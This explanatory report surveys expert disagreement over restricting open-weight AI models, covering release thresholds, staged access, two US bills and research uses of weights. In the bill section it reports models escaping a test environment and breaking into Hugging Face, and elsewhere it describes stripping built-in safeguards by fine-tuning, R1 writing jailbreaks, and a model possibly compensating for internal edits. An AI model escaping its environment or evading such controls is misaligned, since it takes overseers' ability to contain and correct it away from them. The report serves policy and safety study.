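# How AI safety experts divide over restricting open-weight models

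## What open-weight release is and what restricting it would mean

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and people reach it only through an app or a programming interface. Researchers who fear AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether the most capable models should be open or closed. Some would keep a model closed once it passes a certain level of danger. Others are no less worried but think wide access to the weights makes the world safer, or that fighting it would waste effort.

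Meta helped popularize open-weight language models with Llama in 2023. Since then other developers, especially Chinese ones, have brought such models close to the best closed ones, so each decision to publish a model's weights now has greater consequences.

### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

Training a language model produces a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. An algorithm adjusts these numbers while the model works through vast amounts of text, until the model can predict how a text continues. The final values hold most of what the model has learned. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without anyone else knowing.

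A model of that size takes a lot of hardware to run, which partly explains why a company would give its weights away. Within three days of the launch, Moonshot had run out of computing capacity and had to stop taking new subscriptions. Once the weights are public, other companies can host the model on their own machines.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. A developer might fine-tune a general model to draft medical notes or to handle a language that few people write. Someone else can use the same procedure to add a harmful ability or to stop the model from refusing certain requests. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of their closed models, but the training runs on the company's servers, where staff can see what the customer is doing.

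Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use. Developers build some of them into the weights, by training the model to refuse or by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. They add others around the model, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and account bans. A person who downloads the weights gets only the built-in safeguards. Much of the dispute depends on the technical question of how well those safeguards hold up against someone determined to remove them.

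Developers can copy some of a model's abilities even when its weights are private. They do this through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and it costs far less than building the same ability from scratch. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported in October 2026 that others had tried to distill Claude at industrial scale.

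### Why open weights are not open source

People often call open-weight models "open source", which is misleading. Open-source software comes with its code, so a reader can see how it works, change it and build it again. Trained weights can also be changed, but they don't show what data or process produced them, so a reader can do little to understand or rebuild the model. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture to an AI safety class at Harvard, reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Very few prominent models would qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found none with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

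Open weights also come with licences. Some developers use permissive licences that let anyone modify and sell the model. Others attach conditions. A company that earns more than $20 million from hosting Kimi K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, and Meta's Llama licence has an acceptable use policy. Lambert points out that courts have not tested much of this. A licence is also only a contract, so it cannot physically stop someone who intends to break it.

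The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes seven levels of access to AI models, from models that no outsider can use, through apps and programming interfaces, to releases with weights, data and code and no limits on use. Publishing the weights is the step that matters most here. In white-box access, which will come up repeatedly, a developer lets selected researchers inspect or alter a model's internals without publishing the weights.

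### What a developer can do after launch

Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in both ways within two weeks. Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that on 23 October 2026 the model was available only through Moonshot's own service, and that Moonshot had promised the full weights by 4 November. Moonshot released them on 4 November.

Suppose that on 30 October a user had discovered that the model would write a password-stealing program if the request was framed as a film scene. All requests still went through Moonshot, so the company could have added a filter against the trick for every user that afternoon. It could have searched its records for accounts that had already used the trick and closed them. Given a few more days, it could have trained the model to refuse such requests and replaced the old version. If nothing worked, Moonshot could have switched the model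 off.

If the flaw were instead discovered on 10 November, Moonshot could still do all of this on its own service, but not to the copies on other people's machines. It could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it, and people who found the flaw useful would have the least reason to. Moonshot would also have no central records from those copies to search. A capable attacker would not even need the film scene, because fine-tuning is a more direct way to get past the refusals.

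Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where most people find models, can take a model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier for casual misusers. A motivated person can still get a copy from somebody who saved one.

Companies sometimes withdraw closed models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It could not have shut off access this way if the weights had been public.

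Closed models are not fully under control, though. Attackers keep finding ways around filters and refusals. Thieves could also steal the weights, and the result would resemble an open-weight release that nobody had prepared for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no known, publicly confirmed cases of such a theft as of December 2025.

### Open-weight models in December 2026

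The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that combines many tests into one score. On 3 December, the top open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337, while the best publicly available closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 two days after its release. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. For Kimi K3.1 Pro it was 64 days when the weights came out, though Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same level earlier with models they kept private. An American model also ranks near the top in Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较* (a comparison of open-weight models), which uses a different index. There,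 China's DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi lead, and just below them are China's GLM-5.3 and Inkling 2 Small, from the American start-up Thinking Machines.

### What "restricting" can mean

In July 2026 Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other technology companies signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models (Chow, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, 2026). The phrase could cover at least five different kinds of restriction.

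| Restriction | Who has to obey | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own threshold | The company that adopts it | Publishing its own model once tests find a stated level of danger |
| Mandatory testing before release | Developers under that law | Publishing weights without the tests |
| Legal prohibition above a threshold | Developers under that law | Publishing any model above the line; weaker ones stay free |
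| Ban on using foreign models | Users, such as public agencies or companies | Running models from the countries named; domestic developers may still publish |
| Ban on all open weights | Developers under that law | Publishing any weights, however weak the model |

The thresholds in the table are capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law would require stronger protection or forbid release. To decide whether a model has reached one, testers often try to measure uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task compared with the tools that person already has. Marginal risk is broader. It is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technology already pose. A model could give a novice a lot of uplift over a search engine and still add little marginal risk if an equally capable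 model is already free to download.

Company thresholds are the most developed option in practice. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes them as nested if-then commitments, in which a company applies measures it fixed in advance if a model's tested abilities cross a threshold. These measures can go as far as not releasing the model publicly. OpenAI took a similar approach when it tested its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. Its staff fine-tuned the models for harmful tasks, as an attacker might, and reported that even these versions stayed below the company's threshold for high capability. The policies are voluntary, and Zhang thinks it is unclear whether companies would follow them under pressure.

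Mandatory testing goes further, because a company could not opt out. The United States does not have it. In August 2026 the White House showed the main AI companies a voluntary testing framework that covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a story from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The framework excludes American open-weight models, at least at first. Many advocates of testing want the opposite, because they think models whose weights cannot be recalled need more tests before release.

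On a legal prohibition above a threshold, Zhang writes that British and American government bodies have recognised limits on public release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for imposing them. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right points in the chain, because developers lose control once they release the weights.

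The public argument in Washington in 2026 was mostly about the fourth item. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Axios story that officials were weighing procurement limits and security warnings that July to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. The Commerce Department had earlier considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to their technology without a licence. Zhou found that by mid-October the government had not done so and was relying on narrower measures such as procurement bans. Mozilla's technology chief was apparently referring to this ban when writing in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". It would have left American companies free to publish whatever they liked.

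Opponents of restriction often argue against the fifth item. A writer in Just Security opposed "simply shutting down American open-weight development" because the rest of the world would then build on Chinese models. That objection has much less force against a rule that developers must test a model before releasing it. A writer in Tech Policy Press called a ban on open models, foreign or domestic, a terrible idea, but argued that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. It is therefore hard to tell what someone who opposes "a ban" objects to unless they specify the restriction they mean.

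### Who counts as a safety-concerned expert

In this report, a safety-concerned expert is someone whose published work treats catastrophic misuse or loss of control as a serious possibility. Catastrophic misuse includes using a model to help make a biological weapon or to carry out a very destructive cyberattack. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them.

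The test does not depend on which policy a person favours. If only supporters of restriction counted as worried about safety, the experts would agree by definition. Signing the July letter therefore doesn't determine whether an executive counts. Researchers who take misuse seriously but think loss of control far-fetched are borderline cases, and they count too.

These experts also disagree about how fast AI development as a whole should go. They fall roughly into three camps, although some people fit none of them neatly and others have moved between them.

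The pause camp wants to halt development of frontier AI systems, the most capable ones, until developers can show that continuing is safe. Its members generally doubt that present methods can show this.

The conditional-scaling camp accepts continued development if safety measures get stricter as tests find greater abilities in new models. AI companies' if-then policies follow this idea, and some in the camp want governments to make those policies legally binding.

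The national-lead camp thinks safety depends on democracies, usually the United States, staying ahead of their rivals, usually China. Its members fear that if one side slows down alone, the most powerful systems will end up with a government that is less careful or has worse aims.

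## The case for withholding weights above a capability threshold

Most people who want developers to keep the most dangerous models closed have no quarrel with publishing weaker ones. Their objection begins where a model could help someone kill a great many people. The argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can undo a release. Once other people hold copies of the weights, the developer cannot get them back.
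2. Users can remove the safeguards.
3. The developer cannot monitor what people do with their copies.
4. Later improvements can make the model more capable than it was when the developer tested it.
5. Some abilities could cause mass death. The usual example is a model that could guide a non-expert through making a pandemic virus.

The conclusion is that a developer should not publish the weights of a model with abilities like these. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives all five premises in nearly this form.

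### Which premises could turn out false

The first and third premises follow from what publishing weights means, so they hold for every model and no experiment could overturn them. The third has a small exception, because developers can inspect modified versions that people post publicly and can try to hide a signal in the weights that marks later copies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that such methods can expose some kinds of misuse but not all. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, produced the framework together.

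Part of the second premise will always hold, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the protections on the developer's own service. The rest depends on whether the safeguards inside the weights can survive an attacker, which is an empirical question whose answer could change. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) wrote that no reliable method existed for making them survive. Three years later, Tse and colleagues found that the available safeguards still typically fail against the full range of changes an attacker can make. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data holds up much better than adding refusals afterwards.

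The fourth premise is also mixed. Nobody can stop other people from training a published model further, but how much ability they can add has to be measured. The fifth is entirely empirical. It needs evidence that a particular model has the ability, and that someone who wanted to use that ability would get further with the model than without it.

Even if all five premises hold, publishing the weights might still be right if defenders gain more from them than attackers do, or if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Supporters of withholding therefore need a sixth premise, that the added danger outweighs the lost benefits. Much of the factual dispute is about this premise.

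Seger and colleagues accept that publishing the code of ordinary software helps defenders more than attackers, because many people can read it, find the flaws and distribute a fix. But they expect releasing the weights of highly capable AI models to help attackers more. Attackers can switch off a model's safeguards, add new abilities and use the weights to find weaknesses they would otherwise have missed. Repairing a flaw in a model is slow, and there is often no simple equivalent of a software patch.

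In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials. Defending against the virus would take years, even if the work went as well as the American crash programme for Covid vaccines. The argument is strongest for biology, because in hacking, defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws in their own software, provided they do so before attackers exploit them.

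Irreversibility matters to the argument because a developer that wrongly withholds a safe model can publish it next year, while one that publishes a dangerous model cannot recall the copies. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model is dangerous at 5%, and a year of further testing would settle the question. If the developer waits, the public loses a year of benefits in the 95% of cases where the model is safe. If it publishes now, the public suffers all the harm the model does for as long as copies exist in the other 5%. Waiting is better on average if that harm is more than 19 times a year's benefits, because 0.95 divided by 0.05 is 19.

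The developer of a closed model could cut off access when the first harm came to light. That would reduce the harm, so launching immediately would more often be right. The calculation also assumes that nobody else publishes a similar model during the year of waiting. If somebody does, much of the harm happens anyway and waiting achieves little.

### Four versions of the argument

Seger, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and colleagues made a cautious early case for withholding weights in 2023, a few months after Meta released Llama 2. They conceded that existing models arguably did not yet pose the most extreme dangers, but argued that developers would probably soon build some that were too risky to publish, "at least initially". Better safety methods, or a society better prepared for AI-assisted attacks, might make those models safe to publish later. They also doubted that every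 developer would hold back voluntarily, and wanted governments to be able to enforce rules on release through liability, licences or fines.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for withholding dangerous weights on national security grounds. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They compare dangerous weights to a published recipe for a biological weapon, which terrorists could use indefinitely. They think governments can deter other governments but not everyone who can download a model. So they judge that publishing weights able to help make weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than a rival superpower stealing them. They call such a release "irresponsible" and propose an international agreement against publishing any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

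Hendrycks and colleagues say open weights have clear benefits, including for safety research, and want a cost-benefit analysis of each release. They expect withholding weights to work only for a limited time, which would let governments stockpile protective equipment and make critical infrastructure harder to attack. Their argument doesn't require the United States to be the only country with capable AI. They think keeping weights safe from the most capable states is impractical, and want the superpowers to compete in other areas, such as making chips.

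The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes regular surveys of AI news, goes further in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), arguing that sufficiently capable open-weight models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. He presents this as a factual claim, and allows that someone could accept it and still think a release worth the risk. He also admits that the danger has turned out to start at a higher level of capability than he expected. He thinks a person can take advanced AI seriously and support open weights up to some level, but not for systems that match or exceed people at everything.

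Mowshowitz expected open-weight models to match Mythos, the Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, within about a year. He thought society would suffer the damage unless defenders fixed enough of the world's software in time. He considered making the open models themselves safe possible only in theory.

Mowshowitz also argues that withholding a catastrophically dangerous model would leave people freer. If anyone could run such a model at home, he thinks, governments would end up watching everybody who might. Many supporters of open weights value them because no government or company controls who can use them. His argument is a guess about how governments would behave, and he offers little evidence for it, but supporters of openness who distrust governments have reason to take it seriously.

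Amodei's position is the mildest of the four. During the July 2026 argument over Chinese models, some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open weights to protect its business. Amodei rejected such a ban outright in the Anthropic statement and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, a danger that exists whether or not anyone publishes the weights. His second is misuse and models with bad aims of their own, where he thinks open weights may carry more risk for the reasons in the first three premises. Stopping American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, since those businesses are unlikely to plan an attack.

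Amodei instead asked for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment. They would have to be global to work, so China's government would need to agree. He thought it might, at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

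Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about the second premise. Mowshowitz thinks it is permanently true, so he considers the result of any honest test of a very capable open-weight model already known. Amodei wants the tests to determine whether developers can reduce the risk, and he mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable parts as one promising approach. His statement does not say what should happen to a model that fails. Mowshowitz takes him to mean that companies should release such models only once they have dealt with the risks. Without some consequence of that kind, the tests would only inform people about the danger.

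### How a threshold would work

Tse and colleagues give the most detailed account of how a developer could apply a threshold to open weights. Before testing, the developer sets two kinds of lines for each risk area, such as biology or hacking. Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines are early warnings that call for stronger measures.

The testers then estimate the most that a capable attacker could get out of the weights. They have to attack the model themselves, because its answers to harmful questions only show the least it could do for an attacker. They fine-tune it on harmful examples, edit its weights directly, merge it with other models, and try whatever else a downloader could try. In 2023, Seger and colleagues asked for risk assessments to consider fine-tuning, and OpenAI did so for its gpt-oss models in 2025.

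A hypothetical model, running behind its developer's filters, might help novices complete 10% of the difficult steps in a laboratory task that stands in for making a pathogen. After testers strip its refusals and train it on virology papers, that figure might rise to 60%. The 10% figure is more relevant if the developer plans to keep the model closed, as long as the filters work and nobody steals the weights, but 60% is the relevant figure if it plans to publish them. The same safety standard could therefore allow a closed release and rule out an open one without treating open models unfairly.

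How skilled should the imagined attacker be? Tse and colleagues describe four groups:

- ordinary users, who rely on tricks and tools that others have published
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine
- professional teams, which can retrain the whole model and build software around it
- well-resourced actors, with money and computing power comparable to the developer's

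Few people belong to the last two groups, and running the largest models takes a lot of hardware. But one professional team can remove the safeguards and post the modified model for ordinary users to download. Testing only what ordinary users could do themselves would miss this risk.

Tse and colleagues consider a model's test score along with where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and how well society could cope. For instance, a model with some skill in virology would be less of a threat if every company that makes DNA to order checked its orders for dangerous sequences. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds society's ability to cope with it. Tse and colleagues want lower thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones because developers lose most of their controls once they publish the weights.

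The framework has no formula for combining these factors and relies on an overall judgement. That is probably realistic, but two honest assessors could disagree about the same test results. The framework also leaves loss of control out of the risks it treats as worse for open weights. It reports no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk. Somebody who fears AI takeover more than terrorism might therefore think its tests miss the main danger.

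The judgement puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, it restricts access or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, it suspends the release and re-evaluates the model later. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can do little about it, and other people have to strengthen their defences.

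Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. Citing possible misuse, the company first let vetted security partners test the model under controlled conditions. It then widened access through its API and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This shows that a company can delay a release for safety reasons and still publish the weights. It is weaker evidence that staged release catches dangerous models, because Z.AI set the conditions and judged the results itself.

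### Tiers between open and closed

A developer can still give some access to a model that crosses a safety threshold. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose that developers grant access in proportion to how much safety they have demonstrated. Most models would stay fully open. If a model above the threshold still has clear scientific value, the developer could let only approved researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to medical data. The developer could also offer a sandbox, a controlled environment in which researchers experiment with the model without holding the weights.

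Mowshowitz likewise supports white-box access for researchers when full publication would be too dangerous, but warns against repeating the first Llama release, when Meta gave download links to many outsiders and the weights leaked. The same could happen with downloads for approved researchers. A medical database leaking from a university is a serious breach of privacy, but leaking the weights of a model that can design pathogens is equivalent to publishing them. Sandboxes avoid most of this risk, though they limit what researchers can do and need funding.

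Özcan and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and from security agencies that hold classified information. Each company now applies its own standard. In their shorter piece, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they point out that OpenAI judged gpt-oss safe to publish under an internal policy, with no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, so outsiders could not check whether those models were safe.

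They concede that some future models may not be safe to release at any tier of openness, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They think withholding these models might be the safest course, particularly if governments and experts in many countries agreed on it.

### What two American bills would require

In July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills that show what happens when a law that relies on control of a service is applied to a model that anyone can copy. Neither was close to becoming law that autumn. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

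The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, is the simpler one. A company under the bill would have to be able to do four things:

- stop its model from running
- cut off users' access
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the model down altogether

After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps and fine it up to $20 million a day if it disobeyed.

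A developer could do none of this to copies on other people's machines. The bill avoids the conflict by applying only to companies that offer a model through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A developer that only publishes weights would therefore not have to comply, even though open-weight models are the ones that nobody can switch off.

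That could change, because the Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and consider, among other factors, how companies make their weights available. If a later rule extended the shutdown duty to published weights, developers could comply only by not publishing them. Mowshowitz expects supporters of open weights to worry about this, and answers that a government that wanted to ban open models already has other ways to do it.

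In an August interview that his office posted as *AI kill switch bill* (2026), Lieu said the matter was urgent because of unauthorised hacks by closed models, not because of open weights. OpenAI had disclosed in July that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Keeping a model closed evidently does not make it safe, but it does allow somebody to turn it off, and OpenAI deactivated the model involved.

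The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, covers the publication of weights. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's page on the bill. It concerns models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out an attack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

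Releasing weights counts as a "substantial modification" of a model. A developer that first offered a model through its own service and later published the weights, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, would therefore need a new risk assessment for the release if the law covered that developer. It would also have to publish a report by the time of the release. Companies with at least $1 billion in recent AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue would have to write and follow a safety policy with their own risk thresholds and pay for an independent audit each year. The very largest would also need regular assessments by government-licensed outside bodies. The developer would ordinarily still decide whether to publish the weights.

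If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could override that decision and suspend the model's development or release, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Zhang found no legal mechanism for blocking a release, and this power would provide one, at least temporarily.

An order would work better on open weights if it came before publication, when it could still stop the release. A later order could stop the developer's own service and perhaps its next version, but existing copies would stay in use. The order would cover fine-tuned versions of the model, and even new models trained largely on its outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted together with them. Someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

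The proposals differ most in who would judge a model and what would follow if it failed.

| Proposal | Who would judge | What would follow a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues | The developer, with outside audits for the strongest models | Staged or restricted access, or a suspended release |
| Özcan and colleagues | Developers, using standards from AI safety institutes and specialists | A narrower tier of access |
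| Hendrycks and colleagues | Governments, with an international line for virology | No publication above the line |
| Anthropic | Testers under a mandatory, ideally global, system | Left open in the July statement |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, with outside auditors | Whatever the developer's policy provides, or an emergency order |

### Whether mandatory testing would amount to a ban

One objection to Amodei's call for mandatory testing instead of a ban is that the tests would eventually have the effect of a ban on strong open-weight models. Competent testers will try to remove an open-weight model's safeguards before measuring it, because an attacker would, and most current safeguards will not survive. The testers will then be measuring something close to the model's full ability, while an equally capable closed model gets credit for its filters and monitoring. Once the best models are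 dangerous without safeguards, every strong open-weight model will fail and its closed rivals will pass. This would help companies that sell closed models, including Anthropic, although Amodei denies that protecting them is his aim.

Mowshowitz describes a similar complaint about the FRONTIER Act. The first analysis he saw accepted that the bill would not "kill open source", but condemned it because a regulator could move the thresholds. The bill's text only partly supports this fear. The official in charge could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which would exempt more developers, but could not lower them. However, the official would also write the minimum requirements for developers' safety policies and could tighten those.

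His general reply is that no law can both let everyone publish any model, regardless of the consequences, and protect people from catastrophic misuse. He is right that a law must be able to block some releases to have any effect on catastrophic risk, but his argument doesn't establish which ones.

Supporters of testing can also point out that exempting weaker models would leave most open-weight developers alone. A model that failed might be withheld only temporarily, as the staged release of GLM-5.3 suggests, and the threshold could rise as society's defences improved. Some strong models might pass, because a developer that expected a hard test would have a reason to filter dangerous biology out of its training data from the start. A user can still get around filtering by giving the model the missing information in a document, but filtering makes failure less certain than the objection assumes.

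Offering failed models to approved researchers is a weaker reply. It would preserve some of the scientific value, but it would not help a start-up in Nairobi that wants to run a model without depending on a foreign company. A model that only approved people can download is also not open-weight.

The objection is therefore probably right that mandatory testing with real consequences would work as a ban on the most dangerous open-weight models, perhaps for years, if safeguards stay as easy to remove as they are now. Supporters would do better to admit this than to present testing as neutral. But that alone doesn't make testing a mistake. If a model fails because it really could help a small group cause a pandemic, the fact that withholding it amounts to a ban is not a reason to publish it.

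Critics have a stronger case against the pass mark. Someone has to choose how much danger is too much, and which way to lean when the evidence is unclear. Tse and colleagues lean towards caution with open weights, so they would decide doubtful cases against open release. Under the FRONTIER Act, outside assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. A somewhat dangerous model could pass that test if publishing it did enough good, but not under the virology line that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

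## The case for openness: safety research and dispersed power

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe still want the weights of strong models published, either because they think outside researchers can't study a model properly without them, or because they think it would be dangerous for a few companies, or one government, to hold the only strong models. An answer to one of these concerns doesn't address the other.

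### What researchers do with weights

A researcher with an ordinary account on a closed model can send it text and read the reply. With the weights, the same researcher can record the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its layers as it works, and alter them to see how the reply changes. They can also train the model on anything they like, or remove its refusals to find out what it could do without them. They don't need the developer's permission. Tse and colleagues, who want lower danger thresholds for open-weight models, accept that some alignment research needs the weights, as does some interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour.

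Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, studied what scientists do with this freedom. They searched papers from 2019 to 2024 that named one of eight families of open models, found 258 that needed the weights, and compared these with 137 papers that used closed models. Five of the eight kinds of use they identified, such as compressing a model or combining it with another, were impossible without weights. Fine-tuning and examining internals mostly needed weights too, because companies' interfaces offer only limited versions of either. The closed-model papers almost exclusively used the eighth, prompting (sending inputs and reading outputs).

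The count doesn't show how much safety research depends on weights. Miller and colleagues chose their open-model papers because the papers needed weights, and several of the uses, such as measuring how fast a chip runs a model, have little to do with safety.

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, ask which conclusions a closed model can support. Catherine Arnett works at EleutherAI, a non-profit group known for training and publishing open models. They describe three problems:

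- **Versions change.** On a test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them.
- **The product is more than the model.** A company may add hidden instructions, filters and other software. If a closed model refuses a dangerous request, an outsider can't tell whether the model refused or a filter did.
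- **Only text comes out.** A doctor would want to know how much probability a model gives its diagnosis. Asking the model for a figure doesn't reliably reveal this, because it can't read its own probabilities.

Michaelov and colleagues accept that closed models have some research uses. A closed model can prove that a behaviour is possible, and it could in principle support ordinary testing if the company kept old versions available. It can't support research into internal mechanisms. Even open weights aren't always enough for that, because some questions also require the training data or code.

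### Safety studies of DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives R1 as an example of a release that let independent researchers do safety work on a nearly frontier model. The co-authors include Hendrycks and Seger, who have both argued for withholding some weights, so the two sides agree to some extent that open release benefits research.

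The clearest case is *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), for which the interpretability company Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on the full 671-billion-parameter R1. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that separates a model's activations into features, many of which people can recognise. One feature in R1 corresponded to backtracking, when the model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Researchers can "steer" the model by turning a feature up or down. Turning up a feature for answering quickly made R1 reason more briefly when asked about the meaning of life.

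Steering also unexpectedly failed if it began with the first word of R1's reasoning, and worked only after a stock opening like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Another surprise was that when Goodfire pushed some features too far, R1 returned to its original behaviour before eventually becoming incoherent. Goodfire guesses that the model detects the disturbance to its activations and corrects for it, but had not yet tested this systematically. If reasoning models generally do this, editing a model's internals to suppress dishonesty might fail because the model compensates for the edit. None of these experiments would have been possible through an interface that returned only text.

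Not every study of R1 needed the weights, though. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 answered many harmful requests and gives some evidence that it was much less safe than DeepSeek's earlier V3. R1 could also write jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) that worked on R1 itself and on small models from Google and Meta. These are useful warnings, but the researchers ran the tests by prompting, so a stable interface would probably have been enough. Having the weights mainly guaranteed that DeepSeek couldn't change the model midway or close the researchers' accounts.

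*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) depended on access to model weights. It tracked the internal representations of 23 open-weight models across stages of training: the raw model that only predicts text, the version trained to follow instructions, and specialised versions that screen for harmful content. Companies that sell closed models rarely give outsiders the raw version, let alone its activations.

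### Whether researchers need the largest models

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counts outside safety research among the benefits that may outweigh the deaths some open-weight models would cause. A commenter replied that this overestimated the value of large models, because safety researchers had barely used the full R1 or V3. The commenter said they had mostly used a distilled version of R1 with 8 billion parameters and QwQ, which has 32 billion.

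If the commenter is right, developers could publish their small models and keep the large ones closed, and researchers would lose little. Small models become dangerous later than large ones. Removing biology from their training data would also be a smaller loss, because customers who want that knowledge prefer the larger model anyway. Greenblatt answered that researchers did use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, that they would move to bigger ones, and that a model of that size could come close to the frontier.

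Much of the research fits the commenter's description. Most of the models in the papers Miller and colleagues examined had 7 to 70 billion parameters, small enough to run on one specialised chip or a modest cluster. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) studied how R1's reasoning shapes its answers, but used distilled versions of the model. Goodfire acknowledged that most independent researchers would struggle to run the full model, and posted databases of examples so they could explore its features without running it.

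Researchers have since moved some way towards larger models, as Greenblatt predicted. The study of 23 models included some with up to 235 billion parameters, although only six had more than 100 billion. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire extended its methods to Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. Goodfire needed activations for 3 billion tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and one machine with eight chips could process 14,000 tokens a second. Ten such machines would finish in about six hours, using 480 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $1,400 at $3 per chip-hour. Many university groups could afford that. They would find it harder to rebuild the software that runs the model so that it also saves the activations, which took up 33 terabytes even when compressed.

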